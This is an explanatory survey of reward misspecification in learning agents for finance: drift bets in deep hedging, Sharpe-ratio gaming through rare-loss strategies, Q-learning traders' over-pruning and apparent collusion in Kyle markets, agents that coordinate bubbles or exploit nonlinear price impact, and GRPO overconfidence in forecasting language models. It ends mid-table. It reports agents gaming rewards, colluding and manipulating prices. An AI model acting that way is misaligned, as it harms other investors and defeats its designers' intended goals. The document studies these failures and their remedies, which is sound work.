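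For the entropic score, the weights are

weight of path i = e^(−Gᵢ) / (e^(−G₁) + … + e^(−G_N)).

Gᵢ is the strategy's gain on path i after trading costs, in units that make λ equal to 1, and N is the number of paths. The denominator makes the weights sum to 1. For other scores based on a utility function, the weight is the value of one extra dollar on that path, which is lower where the strategy has made money.

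If a share rises by $1 with probability 55% and otherwise falls by $1, the best strategy is to buy about 0.1 shares. The formula multiplies the probability of a rise by e^(−0.1) and that of a fall by e^(0.1). Both results are about 0.497, which rescale to 50% each. If trading a share costs $0.04, the best strategy is to buy only 0.06 shares, and the reweighted probability of a rise is 52%. The average price change under the reweighted probabilities is then a gain of $0.04, equal to the cost of trading a share.

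The weights also remove the average profit from every other strategy. The first strategy is already the best, so adding a little of any other trade cannot improve its score. The addition changes the score in proportion to the trade's weighted average gain after costs, so that average cannot be positive.

When trading is free, these weights also have the smallest KL divergence from the original weights among all those that remove the drift. For a share with 5% drift and 15% volatility, the divergence over 30 trading days is only about 0.007 nats. The companion paper's network learned weights whose divergence converged to this value.

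The method also removes sources of profit other than rising prices. In another test in the companion paper, the share had no drift, but its options were priced for 20% volatility while its actual volatility was 15%, so selling options was profitable. The reweighting gave more weight to the more volatile paths, to bring the share's volatility into line with the option prices.

### Hedges before and after

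Buehler and colleagues first tested whether the reweighting had removed the profits. They fitted a statistical model to the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large European companies, and generated 100,000 paths, each with 30 days of prices for the index and a range of options. Before the reweighting, several options had average gains or losses larger than the trading cost of 0.001. Afterwards, all the averages on new paths were within that cost. A second network, trained to find profits on the reweighted paths, ended with gains close to zero. But it traded at twice the original cost, so the test could have missed small remaining profits.

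The hedging experiment used a generative adversarial network, a neural network trained to produce realistic data, as its simulator. The agents had sold a digital call, which pays a fixed amount if the price ends above the strike, and could trade the underlying asset and two ordinary calls. The first agent trained on the original paths and the second on the reweighted paths. On the original paths, the second agent's profits and losses had thinner tails than the first's. Subtracting the statistical arbitrage strategy from the first agent's trades made the two distributions nearly identical, as expected from the theory.

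Buehler and colleagues then changed the path weights to imitate a market that differs from the simulator. The agent trained on the original paths did much worse, while the other agent's results hardly changed. But the researchers deliberately chose large changes that hurt an agent relying on drift, with KL divergences of 0.05 and 0.5. For a single share with 20% volatility, even 0.05 over 30 trading days corresponds to a change of about 18 percentage points in yearly drift. The experiment shows which hedge is more sensitive to drift, but not how much the reweighting would save in a real market.

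### Is the gap statistical arbitrage?

Horikawa and Nakagawa (2024), in *Relationship between deep hedging and delta hedging*, proved a similar result for complete markets, where traders can reproduce any option's payoff exactly. If trading is free and there is a single best statistical arbitrage strategy, the deep hedge equals the delta hedge plus that strategy. When they raised the drift in a simulation from 0 to 20%, the gap between the two hedges grew under the entropic score but stayed near zero when they scored the agent on the average of its worst 50% of outcomes.

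François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, asked whether this also holds in an incomplete market. They used a GARCH model, in which volatility changes over time and rises more after price falls than after price gains, and fitted it to the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020. The fitted model has an average return of 0.06% a day, or about 15% a year. The agents had sold a 63-day call on an index priced at 100 for a premium of 3.16. They trained on 400,000 paths, traded daily and could borrow up to 100.

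The researchers trained each agent to minimise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst outcomes. At the 95% level, CVaR averages the worst 5% of outcomes, while at the 1% level it averages all but the best 1%, so gains can offset losses. They then examined a "difference strategy" that holds the deep hedge's position minus the delta hedge's. They counted it as statistical arbitrage if its CVaR was below zero, which makes it less risky than doing nothing by this measure.

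| CVaR level | CVaR of the difference strategy | Its average profit | Rank correlation of deep and delta hedge positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −1.31 | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 20% | −0.81 | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 85% | 1.21 | −0.04 | 0.94 |
| 95% | 2.12 | −0.37 | 0.97 |

The answer therefore depends on the risk measure. At levels up to 20%, the difference is statistical arbitrage, and the agent has largely stopped hedging. At 85% and above, the agent makes moderate changes to the delta hedge that reduce risk, and at 95% these changes lose money on average.

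The average profit is almost identical from 1% to 50%, which suggests that the borrowing limit set the size of the bet. Doubling a position doubles its CVaR, so if a bet has a negative CVaR, a larger bet always scores better. The entropic score prevents this by penalising variance.

François and colleagues' agent speculated at the 50% level, whereas Horikawa and Nakagawa's stayed close to the delta hedge at the same level and under essentially the same measure. The two studies used different market models, so a level that is safe in one simulator may not be safe in another. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) repeated the test for agents that hedge with options and found no statistical arbitrage.

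François and colleagues also warn that Buehler's reweighting may not prevent speculation, because the strategy at 50% is speculative without meeting their own definition of statistical arbitrage. This warning seems too strong. Buehler and colleagues' definition covers any strategy with a positive average profit, so the reweighting would remove the profit from this one too. A poor risk measure would still be a problem, because without drift or trading costs every strategy has the same average profit, and a score close to a plain average gives the agent little reason to hedge.

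### Penalising only losses

François and colleagues suggest a risk measure that gives no credit for gains, though it reduces profit somewhat. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) used a reward of this kind on real S&P 500 option prices. His agents owned a call and hedged it by selling the index short. The reward was constant on days without a loss and fell in proportion to the loss on other days. For each year from 2015 to 2023, he trained an agent on earlier data and compared it with a Black–Scholes delta hedge, without trading costs.

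In every year, the agents' average short position was smaller than the delta hedge's, which left them with some exposure to a rising index. Their reward was significantly better than the delta hedge's in five of the years and significantly worse in 2022, when the index fell 19.9%. On days in 2022 when the index and the call both fell, the agent's short position recovered 92% of the call's average loss, compared with about 101% for the delta hedge.

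This exposure may be a sound hedge rather than a bet on drift. When the index falls, the volatility implied by option prices usually rises, which supports the value of the call, so a smaller short position can be the better hedge. Zernikov gives this as the main explanation, and finds the effect was weak in 2022. But drift remains in the data even when the agent is rewarded only for avoiding losses. In a rising market, a short position loses money on more days, and a smaller one reduces those losses. Zernikov's comparison does not separate the two explanations.

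### Where the remedy applies

Reweighting changes how often the agent trains on each path but cannot add a path that the simulator never produces, such as a crash worse than any it generates. It also fails if the simulator mistakenly allows riskless profits, because a larger position is then always better and no best strategy exists. Testing on simulated paths can hide such faults. *Deep Hedging Under Realistic Market Frictions* (2026) points out that many deep hedging studies use simulated prices and a benchmark that largely ignores trading costs, both of which tend to favour the learned policy.

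The reward stays the same, so the protection lasts only while the agent trains on reweighted paths. If its designers later continued training on real returns, the reward would again favour a bet on drift.

The method suits hedging because a hedger doesn't need to know which way prices will move. If an agent had to predict prices, the method would remove the signal along with the error. In the earlier example, reweighting changes the 55% chance of a rise to 50% whether the 55% reflects a real pattern or a lucky sample, so an agent trained on the reweighted paths couldn't learn either one.

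## Steady returns that hide rare losses

Buehler and colleagues' reweighting can't protect an agent from a crash that the simulator never produces. A record of real returns can have the same gap. Suppose a strategy gains 1% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 99% in the other, which comes at random. Its expected return is zero (0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 99%), and anyone who leaves all their money in it will eventually lose nearly everything. Most short records contain only gains:

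| Length of record | Share of records with no loss | Total gain in those records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 89% | 13% |
| 3 years | 70% | 43% |
| 10 years | 30% | 230% |

An agent trained on one three-year record therefore has a 70% chance of learning that this strategy beats cash every month. The returns in such a record never vary, so the measured Sharpe ratio is infinite. If a designer backtests ten such strategies with unrelated risks, at least one will almost certainly have a record with no losses, and it will rank by this measure above any strategy whose returns vary.

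With enough independent records, a learner would find the true average, because the losses in the 30% of records that contain one cancel the gains. But if the loss is delayed, collecting more records only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average. If the loss can't arrive in the first year, 79% of three-year records are clean, and the average return across all of them is 0.33% a month. If it can't arrive for three years, every record is clean and the average is 1% a month.

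### Raising a Sharpe ratio without skill

Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out how far a fund manager with no forecasting ability can raise a Sharpe ratio. Very high returns can lower the ratio, because they may add proportionally more to the standard deviation than to the average. To illustrate this, the researchers imagined analysts who knew in advance which companies would do best within each industry. On US data from 1981 to 1999, such analysts would typically have gained 20% to 140% a year and never had a losing year. A fund split equally among them would still have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26.

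A manager who sells call options receives money now and gives up gains above the strike. Selling puts also brings in money, but the manager must cover the buyer's losses below the strike. Goetzmann and his colleagues calculated the effect for a share with an expected return of 15% and a volatility of 15%, and a risk-free rate of 5%.

| Portfolio | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
| --- | --- |
| One share | 0.631 |
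| One share, 0.84 calls sold | 0.731 |
| One share, 0.77 calls and 2.58 puts sold | 0.743 |
| Best possible combination of options | 0.748 |

The options are priced by the Black–Scholes formula, so none of the improvement comes from mispricing. The improvement is fairly small because these true Sharpe ratios account for every possible crash. The measured ratio can rise much further in a short record without a crash.

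The manager can also change the level of risk after seeing early results. To get the highest Sharpe ratio over the whole period, the manager should aim for a future average return of

past average × (1 + 1/S₁²) / (1 + 1/S₂²),

where S₁ is the Sharpe ratio so far, S₂ is the best one available from now on, and both averages are above the risk-free rate. Suppose S₂ is 0.6 and past returns had a standard deviation of 15%. After a lucky start with an average of 14% a year, the manager should aim for only 8%. After a poor start with an average of 2%, the target is 30%, which requires far more risk. If the past average is negative, the formula no longer applies, and the manager should borrow as much as possible.

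None of these changes depends on what the market is likely to do. An agent could learn the same habit if it is rewarded for the Sharpe ratio of a whole episode and can see its results so far.

### A fund that sells puts

In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) uses actual market prices to calculate how a hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, would have performed from 1992 to 1999. The fund regularly sells S&P 500 put options with strikes about 7% below the index and no more than three months to expiry.

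| | Fund | S&P 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Yearly Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |

The fund's two worst months were August and September 1998, when Russia's debt default disrupted markets around the world. The fund still gained 87.3% that year.

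Goetzmann and his colleagues describe a case reported in the *Wall Street Journal*. Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund, claimed the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry in 1998, apparently in part because it sold puts on US stock indices. Its manager reportedly said the fund could guarantee 1–2% a month in flat or rising markets and would lose money only if the stocks fell more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago, which had invested in the fund, lost nearly $43 million.

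### Paying for a clean record

Changing how investors pay managers may not discourage such strategies. Foster and Young, in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010), prove that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Makarov and Plantin, in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (2015), also regard strategies with very rare, large losses as especially good at disguising luck as skill.

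*The Hedge Fund Game* (2008), an earlier paper by Foster and Young, describes how an unskilled trader can use options to copy a skilled trader's returns without knowing how the skilled trader earns them. Suppose the skilled trader gains 1% in a month and interest rates are zero. The unskilled trader has $100 and sells, for its fair price of $1, a contract that pays $101 if an event with a 1-in-101 chance occurs. If the event doesn't occur, the unskilled trader has $101 and has matched the skilled trader's return. If it does, the buyer takes the whole fund.

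The trader can repeat this every month, choosing the size of the contract to match each gain. Since every contract is fairly priced, a trader who has to multiply the fund by M succeeds with probability 1/M. Matching a 43% gain over three years therefore works 70% of the time.

Postponing the bonus can even make the problem worse. Suppose a manager invests $100 million in the strategy from the start of this section and receives 20% of the total profit when the contract ends. Under a three-year contract, the manager has a 70% chance of receiving $8.6 million, so the expected bonus is $6.0 million. Under an eight-year contract, the chance is only 38%, but the bonus would be $32 million, which raises the expected bonus to $12.2 million. The investors' expected profit before fees is zero in both cases.

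Foster and Young find that clawbacks, which let investors recover bonuses they have already paid, don't prevent gaming unless investors can also inspect the manager's positions and strategies. Penalties for poor performance still leave unskilled managers with a substantial share of the fees.

### A measure designed to resist manipulation

Scores are easier to protect than pay, partly because a score can fall without limit and a manager's pay cannot. In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), Goetzmann and the same three co-authors propose a score that a manager without special information or skill can't expect to improve. Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, gives the formula, in which the average is over all periods in the record:

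Θ = 1/((1 − ρ) × Δt) × ln(average of [(1 + r)/(1 + r_f)]^(1 − ρ))

Here r is the return in one period, r_f is the risk-free return, Δt is the length of a period in years and ρ is the investor's aversion to risk, usually set between 2 and 4. The result, Θ, is a yearly rate. An investor with that ρ would be equally happy with a riskless investment that paid Θ more than the risk-free rate.

With ρ = 2 and a risk-free rate of zero, each month contributes 1/(1 + r) to the average. In the example, a month with a 1% gain contributes 0.99 and the month with the 99% loss contributes 100. Over 100 months with one loss, the average is 1.98, so

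Θ = −12 × ln 1.98 ≈ −8.2.

An investment certain to lose half its value every month would have this same score. The Sharpe ratio for the same 100 months is zero, which does not indicate ruin.

ρ is set to the market's expected return above the risk-free rate, divided by the variance of its logarithmic returns, so that holding the market is the best strategy for a manager with no special information. For a market with an excess return of 6% and a volatility of 16%, ρ is about 2.3. Changing the level of risk after a good or bad start doesn't help, because each month enters the average separately.

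This separation would also suit reinforcement learning, because a designer could turn each month's contribution into that month's reward. With ρ = 2 and a risk-free rate of zero, maximising Θ is the same as maximising the average of r/(1 + r). A 1% gain then gives a reward of 0.0099, and a 99% loss gives a reward of −99.

The guarantee applies to the expected score over all possible histories, so a single record can still mislead. The example strategy has no loss in 70% of three-year records, and in those records its Θ is 11.9% a year, whatever the value of ρ. With ρ = 3, Lo's fund has a Θ of about 35% a year under an approximation that Rácz describes, compared with about 10% for the S&P 500.

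Rácz also describes the doubt ratio, a test by Brown and colleagues that compares the scores at two values of ρ to detect suspiciously smooth records. They found ratios above 150 for 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and other statistical tests also flagged about 80% of those 34. A clean record of the example strategy has an infinite doubt ratio. But Lo's fund has a ratio of about 20, not far above the index's 16, because its monthly returns varied a good deal.

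### Risk-adjusted rewards for trading agents

A Sharpe ratio describes a whole series of returns, while most reinforcement-learning methods use a reward at every step. Moody and Saffell's differential Sharpe ratio, which they used to train trading agents in 2001, measures how much the latest return r changes a running Sharpe ratio:

reward = [B × (r − A) − ½ × A × (r² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

A is a running average of past returns and B is a running average of their squares. If past returns average 1% with a standard deviation of 2%, the rewards are:

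| Latest return | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| −99% | −675 |
| 0% | −0.31 |
| 1% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 1.25 |
| 10% | −0.31 |

The reward is highest for a return of 5%, and a 10% gain earns no more reward than a return of zero. The agent therefore has the same incentive to give up large gains as Goetzmann's managers do. Moody and Saffell also proposed a version that avoids penalising large gains by counting only downside variation as risk. Both versions give a very low reward for a 99% loss, but only if it occurs during training.

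Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which François and colleagues' hedging agents minimised, has the same limitation. If the example strategy has one loss in 100 months, its worst 5% of months are one loss of 99% and four gains of 1%, so the CVaR, their average, is a loss of 19%. If it has no loss in that period, its worst months are all gains of 1%, and an agent trained to minimise CVaR would prefer the strategy to cash.

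The hedging agents had much more tail data than a three-year record of monthly returns provides. The worst 5% of their simulated paths contained 20,000 outcomes, while the worst 5% of 36 monthly returns is fewer than two.

### Losses missing from the record

No formula can reveal a loss that the record doesn't contain, and even a long record gives a poor estimate of how often rare losses happen. Lo calculates that it would take 475 years of data to estimate the probability of an event that has a 5% chance of happening each year, with a standard error of one percentage point. In the example, if the monthly chance of a loss were 0.5% instead of 1%, the strategy would earn 0.5% a month on average. Estimating a 1% monthly chance with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points would take about 130 years of data.

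Designers can instead use a stress scenario, which means choosing a loss and calculating its effect. Lo's fund began in December 1991 with $10 million and sold 2,300 puts, each covering 100 units of the S&P 500. The index stood at 387, the strike was 360 and the buyers paid $4.625 per unit. In October 1987, the index had fallen by almost 22%. If it had fallen 22% from 387 by the time these puts expired, the fund would have lost $12.3 million, more than all its capital.

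The designer can then turn the scenario into a position limit. If such a fall may cost the fund at most 20% of its capital, the fund can sell only about 370 puts, which cuts its income from them to about a sixth. An agent cannot exceed a limit that the trading system enforces, however much reward a larger position would bring.

Banning options does not prevent this kind of risk, because a fund can reproduce it by trading shares. Lo's second invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, holds only shares and cash, buying shares when prices fall and selling them when prices rise. Its trades in one company's shares reproduce the risk of having sold a put on 10 million shares. The fund starts with 7,057 shares at $40. When the price falls from $40.25 to $36.50 in a week, it increases its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013.

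A stress test of the opening position would measure the loss on only 7,057 shares, but in a long decline the fund could end up holding millions. The designer therefore needs to run the trading policy through the scenario, including the trades it makes as prices fall. The scenarios need to vary in timing and size so that the agent can't memorise one crash, and the designer should keep some out of training for testing.

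## Traders that give up good actions after bad luck

Fresh noise averages out only if the agent keeps trying an action, because an agent that stops after a bad result never collects the later results that would correct its estimate. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found this error in simulated traders trained with Q-learning, the method that DQN extends with a neural network. These traders gave up the actions that competed hardest with other traders, so the error raised profits for all of them.

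### The Kyle market

The simulation extends a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In each period, an asset has a true value that only a few informed traders know. They place orders, and noise traders, who trade for unrelated reasons, add a random order. The market maker sees only the total, so it can't tell which orders are informed. It sets

price = expected value + λ × total order,

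where λ is the price impact of each share. An informed trader earns the gap between the true value and the price on every share it buys. A larger order earns this gap on more shares but also narrows it.

Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than expected, λ is $0.01 and two informed traders know the value. If the noise traders' orders cancel out, the results are:

| Orders | Price rise | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
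| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 and 400 | $8.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 and 300 | $6.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 450 and 300 | $7.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

The first row is the competitive outcome, or Nash equilibrium, in which neither trader can gain by changing its order alone. A cartel would choose the second row because it gives the highest combined profit. But either trader could then earn another $225 by ordering 450 shares while the other's order stayed the same, as in the third row.

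### One unlucky trade

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with an estimate, Q, of the value of each action in each state. After a trade, it updates only the entry for the action it took:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × highest Q in the next state)

Dou and colleagues call α the forgetting rate, because a higher α gives less weight to past results. The discount factor, ρ, sets how much future profit counts. The agent sometimes explores by choosing a random action instead of the one with the highest estimate, but does so less often as training continues.

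Suppose one trader always orders 300 shares and the agent chooses between 300 and 450. Leave out future profit, let α be 0.1, and start with correct estimates of $1,800 and $2,025. The agent orders 450, but the noise traders happen to buy 1,000 shares, which raises the price by another $10. The agent loses $2,475, and its estimate for 450 shares becomes

0.9 × 2,025 + 0.1 × (−2,475) = 1,575.

The agent now prefers to order 300 shares. Its estimate for 450 stays at $1,575 until it tries that order again.

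If the noise traders had sold 1,000 shares instead, the agent would have earned $6,525 and its estimate would have risen to $2,475. That estimate would have been wrong by the same amount, but the agent would have kept ordering 450 shares. Ten average results would have brought the estimate down to about $2,180, and twenty to about $2,080.

Dou and colleagues call this one-sided error over-pruning. It can affect any action, but it affects large orders most because the noise in profit is proportional to order size. The same purchase by the noise traders costs the agent $4,500 on 450 shares and $3,000 on 300.

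Suppose the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 1,000 shares and α is 0.01. While an action is in use, its estimate has a standard deviation of about $319 for 450 shares and $213 for 300. Suppose also that the agent abandons an action when its estimate falls below $1,000. At any given moment, the estimate for 450 shares is about eight times as likely to be below $1,000 as the estimate for 300, even though the larger order earns more on average.

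Early exploration doesn't prevent traders from giving up good actions after bad luck. Dou and colleagues calculate that their agents try each action at random more than a million times, but with a learning rate (α) of 0.01, half the weight of an estimate comes from the last 69 results.

If both traders give up large orders, each earns $1,800 instead of $1,600. Either one could do better by ordering more, but its estimate for the larger order is too low.

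### Profits and prices in the simulation

Dou and colleagues' main simulations have two informed traders, with α at 0.01 and ρ at 0.95. The simulations also include investors who buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above, whatever the asset is worth in that period. The market maker estimates its pricing rule from the last 10,000 periods. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped each run only when the traders' strategies had not changed for a million periods. Runs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, depending on the settings.

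The profit index in the table is 0 for competitive profits and 1 for those of a perfect cartel.

| | Low noise | High noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of noise orders | 0.1 | 100 |
| Profit index | 0.75 | about 0.7 |
| Average profit of each informed trader | 54 | 54 |
| Average loss of the other investors | 108 | 88 |
| Average loss of the noise traders | about 0 | 20 |

An index of 0.75 means that the informed traders earned about 10% more than in competition.

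Smaller orders also reveal less of what the informed traders know. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness as the variance of the informed traders' orders divided by the variance of the noise traders' orders. If price impact stays the same, an index of 0.75 means orders are about 12.5% smaller than in competition, which lowers informativeness by about 23%. A perfect cartel would lower it by 44%. Noise has a far larger effect, because the variance of the noise traders' orders is a million times greater in the high-noise market.

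The profit index alone is weak evidence of over-pruning, because two traders choosing at random from the 15 available order sizes would have an index of about 0.68. Those sizes ranged from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one, or from 290 to 410 shares in the earlier example. The stronger evidence is that at high noise the index depended on the forgetting rate, α. It was about 0.1–0.2 with the lowest rate and 0.8–0.9 with the highest.

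### Price triggers

Dou and colleagues attribute the extra profit at low noise to a different mechanism, a price-trigger strategy. Each agent observes the previous period's price and true value. The noise traders barely move the price, so an unusually large price change means that an informed trader has placed a large order. The agents learned to place small orders after a normal price and large ones after an abnormal price. This strategy can sustain a cartel because a trader that cheats gains in one period but loses in the next.

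The agents can learn this without modelling each other's behaviour. During early exploration, large orders look best after any price. As exploration fades, both agents place large orders, which produce abnormal prices and low profits. The Q-learning update includes the value of the next state, so the estimated value of a large order after a normal price gradually falls. Eventually a small order looks better after a normal price, while a large order remains the better choice after an abnormal one.

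To test this, Dou and colleagues forced one trained agent to trade more aggressively for one period. It gained at the other's expense, but in the next period both agents traded more aggressively and earned less than usual. When the researchers trained agents that could not observe the previous price, the profit index fell to zero. In the high-noise market, the other agent did not react to a forced deviation.

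The two mechanisms, price triggers and over-pruning, respond differently to noise. As noise increases from a very low level, price triggers become less reliable, which lowers the profit index. Beyond a certain level, more noise increases over-pruning and the index rises again.

### Forcing one trader to deviate

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that an outcome is collusive only if the other traders punish a deviation enough to make it unprofitable. To test this, they copy a running market and force one agent in the copy to deviate for one period. Both versions use the same random draws, so any difference in the rival's behaviour must come from the deviation. The test detects punishment where it exists. In a game where Q-learning agents set prices, the rival answered a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the deviating agent lost money.

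In the Kyle market, where the noise orders and the asset's value had the same standard deviation, Q-learning agents reduced their orders by 86% of the gap between the competitive and cartel levels. Rivals did not react to a deviation, and deviating paid 23% of a period's competitive profit, so nothing was enforcing the small orders.

Two further tests point to a learning error. Agents that ignored future profit had no reason to fear punishment, yet they traded even less than a cartel would. An agent with no rival also traded too little. Its shortfall was about 0.91 × √α, where α is the forgetting rate. At the rate of 0.15 that Tran and Yu used, its order was about 0.35 below the optimal order of 1 per unit of value.

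### Updating the orders not placed

Tran and Yu removed the bias with counterfactual updates. After each trade, the agent updates its estimate for every order it could have placed, using the profit that order would have earned. In the earlier example, the noise traders' purchase of 1,000 shares would have turned a 300-share order into a loss of $1,200. The estimates become:

- 450 shares: 0.9 × 2,025 + 0.1 × (−2,475) = 1,575
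- 300 shares: 0.9 × 1,800 + 0.1 × (−1,200) = 1,500

The larger order still has the higher estimate. A worse shock could reverse the ranking, but both estimates keep updating, which would correct it. Using this method, Tran and Yu's agents traded slightly more than in competition (an index of −0.10).

The calculation is similar to the earlier one for traders too small to move the price, except that it must include the agent's own price impact. Dou and colleagues did not use such updates because these require an accurate model of the market, which a real trader may not have.

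Lowering the forgetting rate also reduces the bias, though training takes longer. Dou and colleagues tested different pairs of forgetting rates at high noise:

| Forgetting rates | First trader's profit index | Second trader's profit index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 and 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

A designer who tests an agent only against copies of itself would choose the higher forgetting rate, because more biased learners earn more when they trade against each other. The same agent loses almost all of that extra profit against a more accurate learner. In another experiment, agents that learned their own forgetting rates along with their trading strategies could settle on high rates.

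### Weak punishment at low noise

Tran and Yu also tested Q-learning agents in Dou and colleagues' low-noise market. The rival traded more aggressively after a deviation, but only by 0.41 per unit of value, with a margin of error of 0.15. That increase is about 0.25% of what a competitive trader orders, which is about 167 per unit of value by the market's parameters. The deviation was still profitable, though it gained only about 1% of a period's competitive profit.

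Both studies therefore found a response at low noise that disappears at high noise. They differ on whether the response is strong enough to sustain a cartel. Dou and colleagues say their low-noise outcome is approximately a Nash equilibrium, which would mean that agents gain little or nothing by deviating. Tran and Yu's agents also captured less of the cartel's extra profit, with a profit index of 0.28 compared with 0.75.

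The settings may explain part of the difference. Dou and colleagues found that price triggers work best when the forgetting rate suits how fast exploration declines. Tran and Yu's standard forgetting rate was 15 times higher, and their agents could choose orders up to 1.5 times the largest competitive order. Neither study isolates the effect of these settings.

Agents trained with other learning algorithms can punish deviations more strongly. Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, trained ten pairs of PPO agents to sell 100 units each over ten periods in a market with almost no noise. Selling quickly lowers the price for both agents. All ten pairs learned to sell more slowly at first than competitive traders would, which reduced their costs. The researchers then forced one agent to make a different first trade, taken from a schedule that would have been profitable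 if the other agent had not responded. The other agent sold faster over the next few periods, and in every pair this cost the deviating agent more than it had gained.

Low trading volumes can also arise by coincidence. Tran and Yu used GRPO to train a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, against copies of itself in a Kyle market. The model learned to place an order equal to the asset's value, a number given in its prompt. In that market, a cartel would order 1.06 times the value, so the copies looked like a cartel and earned similar profits. But the model placed the same orders when it traded alone, and its copies did not respond to any forced deviation.

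### The word "collusion"

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement and implies wrongdoing. Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that their traders had no agreement, communication or intent.

Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour, without requiring an agreement. Under their definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would in competition and each could gain in the short term by deviating, at a cost to the others. This covers both mechanisms. Tran and Yu's definition doesn't require an agreement either, but it requires punishment that makes deviating unprofitable, so it excludes over-pruning.

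Brown's objection is strongest for the high-noise market, where each agent is mistaken about the value of a larger order. Price triggers are closer to what economists mean by tacit collusion, in which competitors restrain themselves because they expect retaliation. Other investors lose money in both cases, but the remedies differ. Better value estimates would correct over-pruning without necessarily stopping agents from learning to punish each other.

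### Moving the price that sets the reward

In the Kyle market, informed traders earn more by moving the price less. An agent can also profit by moving the price deliberately, which is a form of causal Goodhart. At the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein presented later work with Dou and Ji on agents that plan over several periods. These agents learned to coordinate. They traded aggressively in the same direction to create a bubble, then unwound their positions together, which caused a crash-like reversal. This behaviour made prices more volatile.

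A single agent can also manipulate prices if price impact is not proportional to order size. Suppose an order for n shares moves the price permanently by $0.10 × √n. An agent that buys 100 shares one at a time raises the price by $10 and pays an average of about $5 above the starting price. If it then sells all 100 in one order, the price falls by only $1. Even if every share sells at that lower price, the agent makes about $4 a share without knowing anything about the asset's value.

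*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) studies this problem in a simulated market with nonlinear price impact. It compares a reinforcement-learning agent with a strategy calculated from an estimated market model, when both have limited data. The researchers conclude that learning algorithms can exploit nonlinear price impact and call for carefully designed rewards and regulatory safeguards.

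Rewarding the agent only for cash profits would not prevent this kind of manipulation, because the profits are real. An agent can't learn it from a replay of recorded prices, but in a simulator with realistic price impact, it can discover that moving the price can be profitable.

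## Language models trained on prediction-market outcomes

Some researchers train language models to forecast events rather than trade, because an agent that can't trade can't profit from moving the price. They reward the models for the accuracy of their probabilities. Prediction markets supply thousands of questions with known answers. On a market such as Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A contract that costs $0.70 is worth buying only if the event has more than a 70% chance, so the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the probability.

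In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model then wrote out its reasoning and a probability. Honest forecasts received the highest reward on average, but a standard training algorithm still made the model overconfident.

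### A reward for honest probabilities

The reward was the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)².

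The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true belief. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also a proper scoring rule.

A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to gamble, but the score on any one question still depends on luck. If the true probability is 70%, a forecast of 80% scores better than a forecast of 70% whenever the event happens. The 70% forecast has a better Brier score by only 0.01 on average, and reaching an expected t-statistic of 2 for that difference takes about 340 independent questions of this kind.

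Researchers also use the expected calibration error to measure whether events happen as often as the forecasts imply. They sort the forecasts into bins, usually ten, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. The error is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. A model can have a low error with little skill. For example, if 40% of all events happen, a model that answers 40% to every question has an error of zero.

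### Dividing by the standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

All the answers to a question are scored against the same outcome, so the forecast closest to that outcome scores best, even if it was too confident. Overconfident forecasts often score slightly better than well-calibrated ones, but occasionally score much worse. The model can learn the right probability only if training keeps those large losses at their full size.

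Suppose the true probability is 70% and the group contains two forecasts, 65% and 75%. They are equally far from the truth, so their expected Brier scores are the same.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
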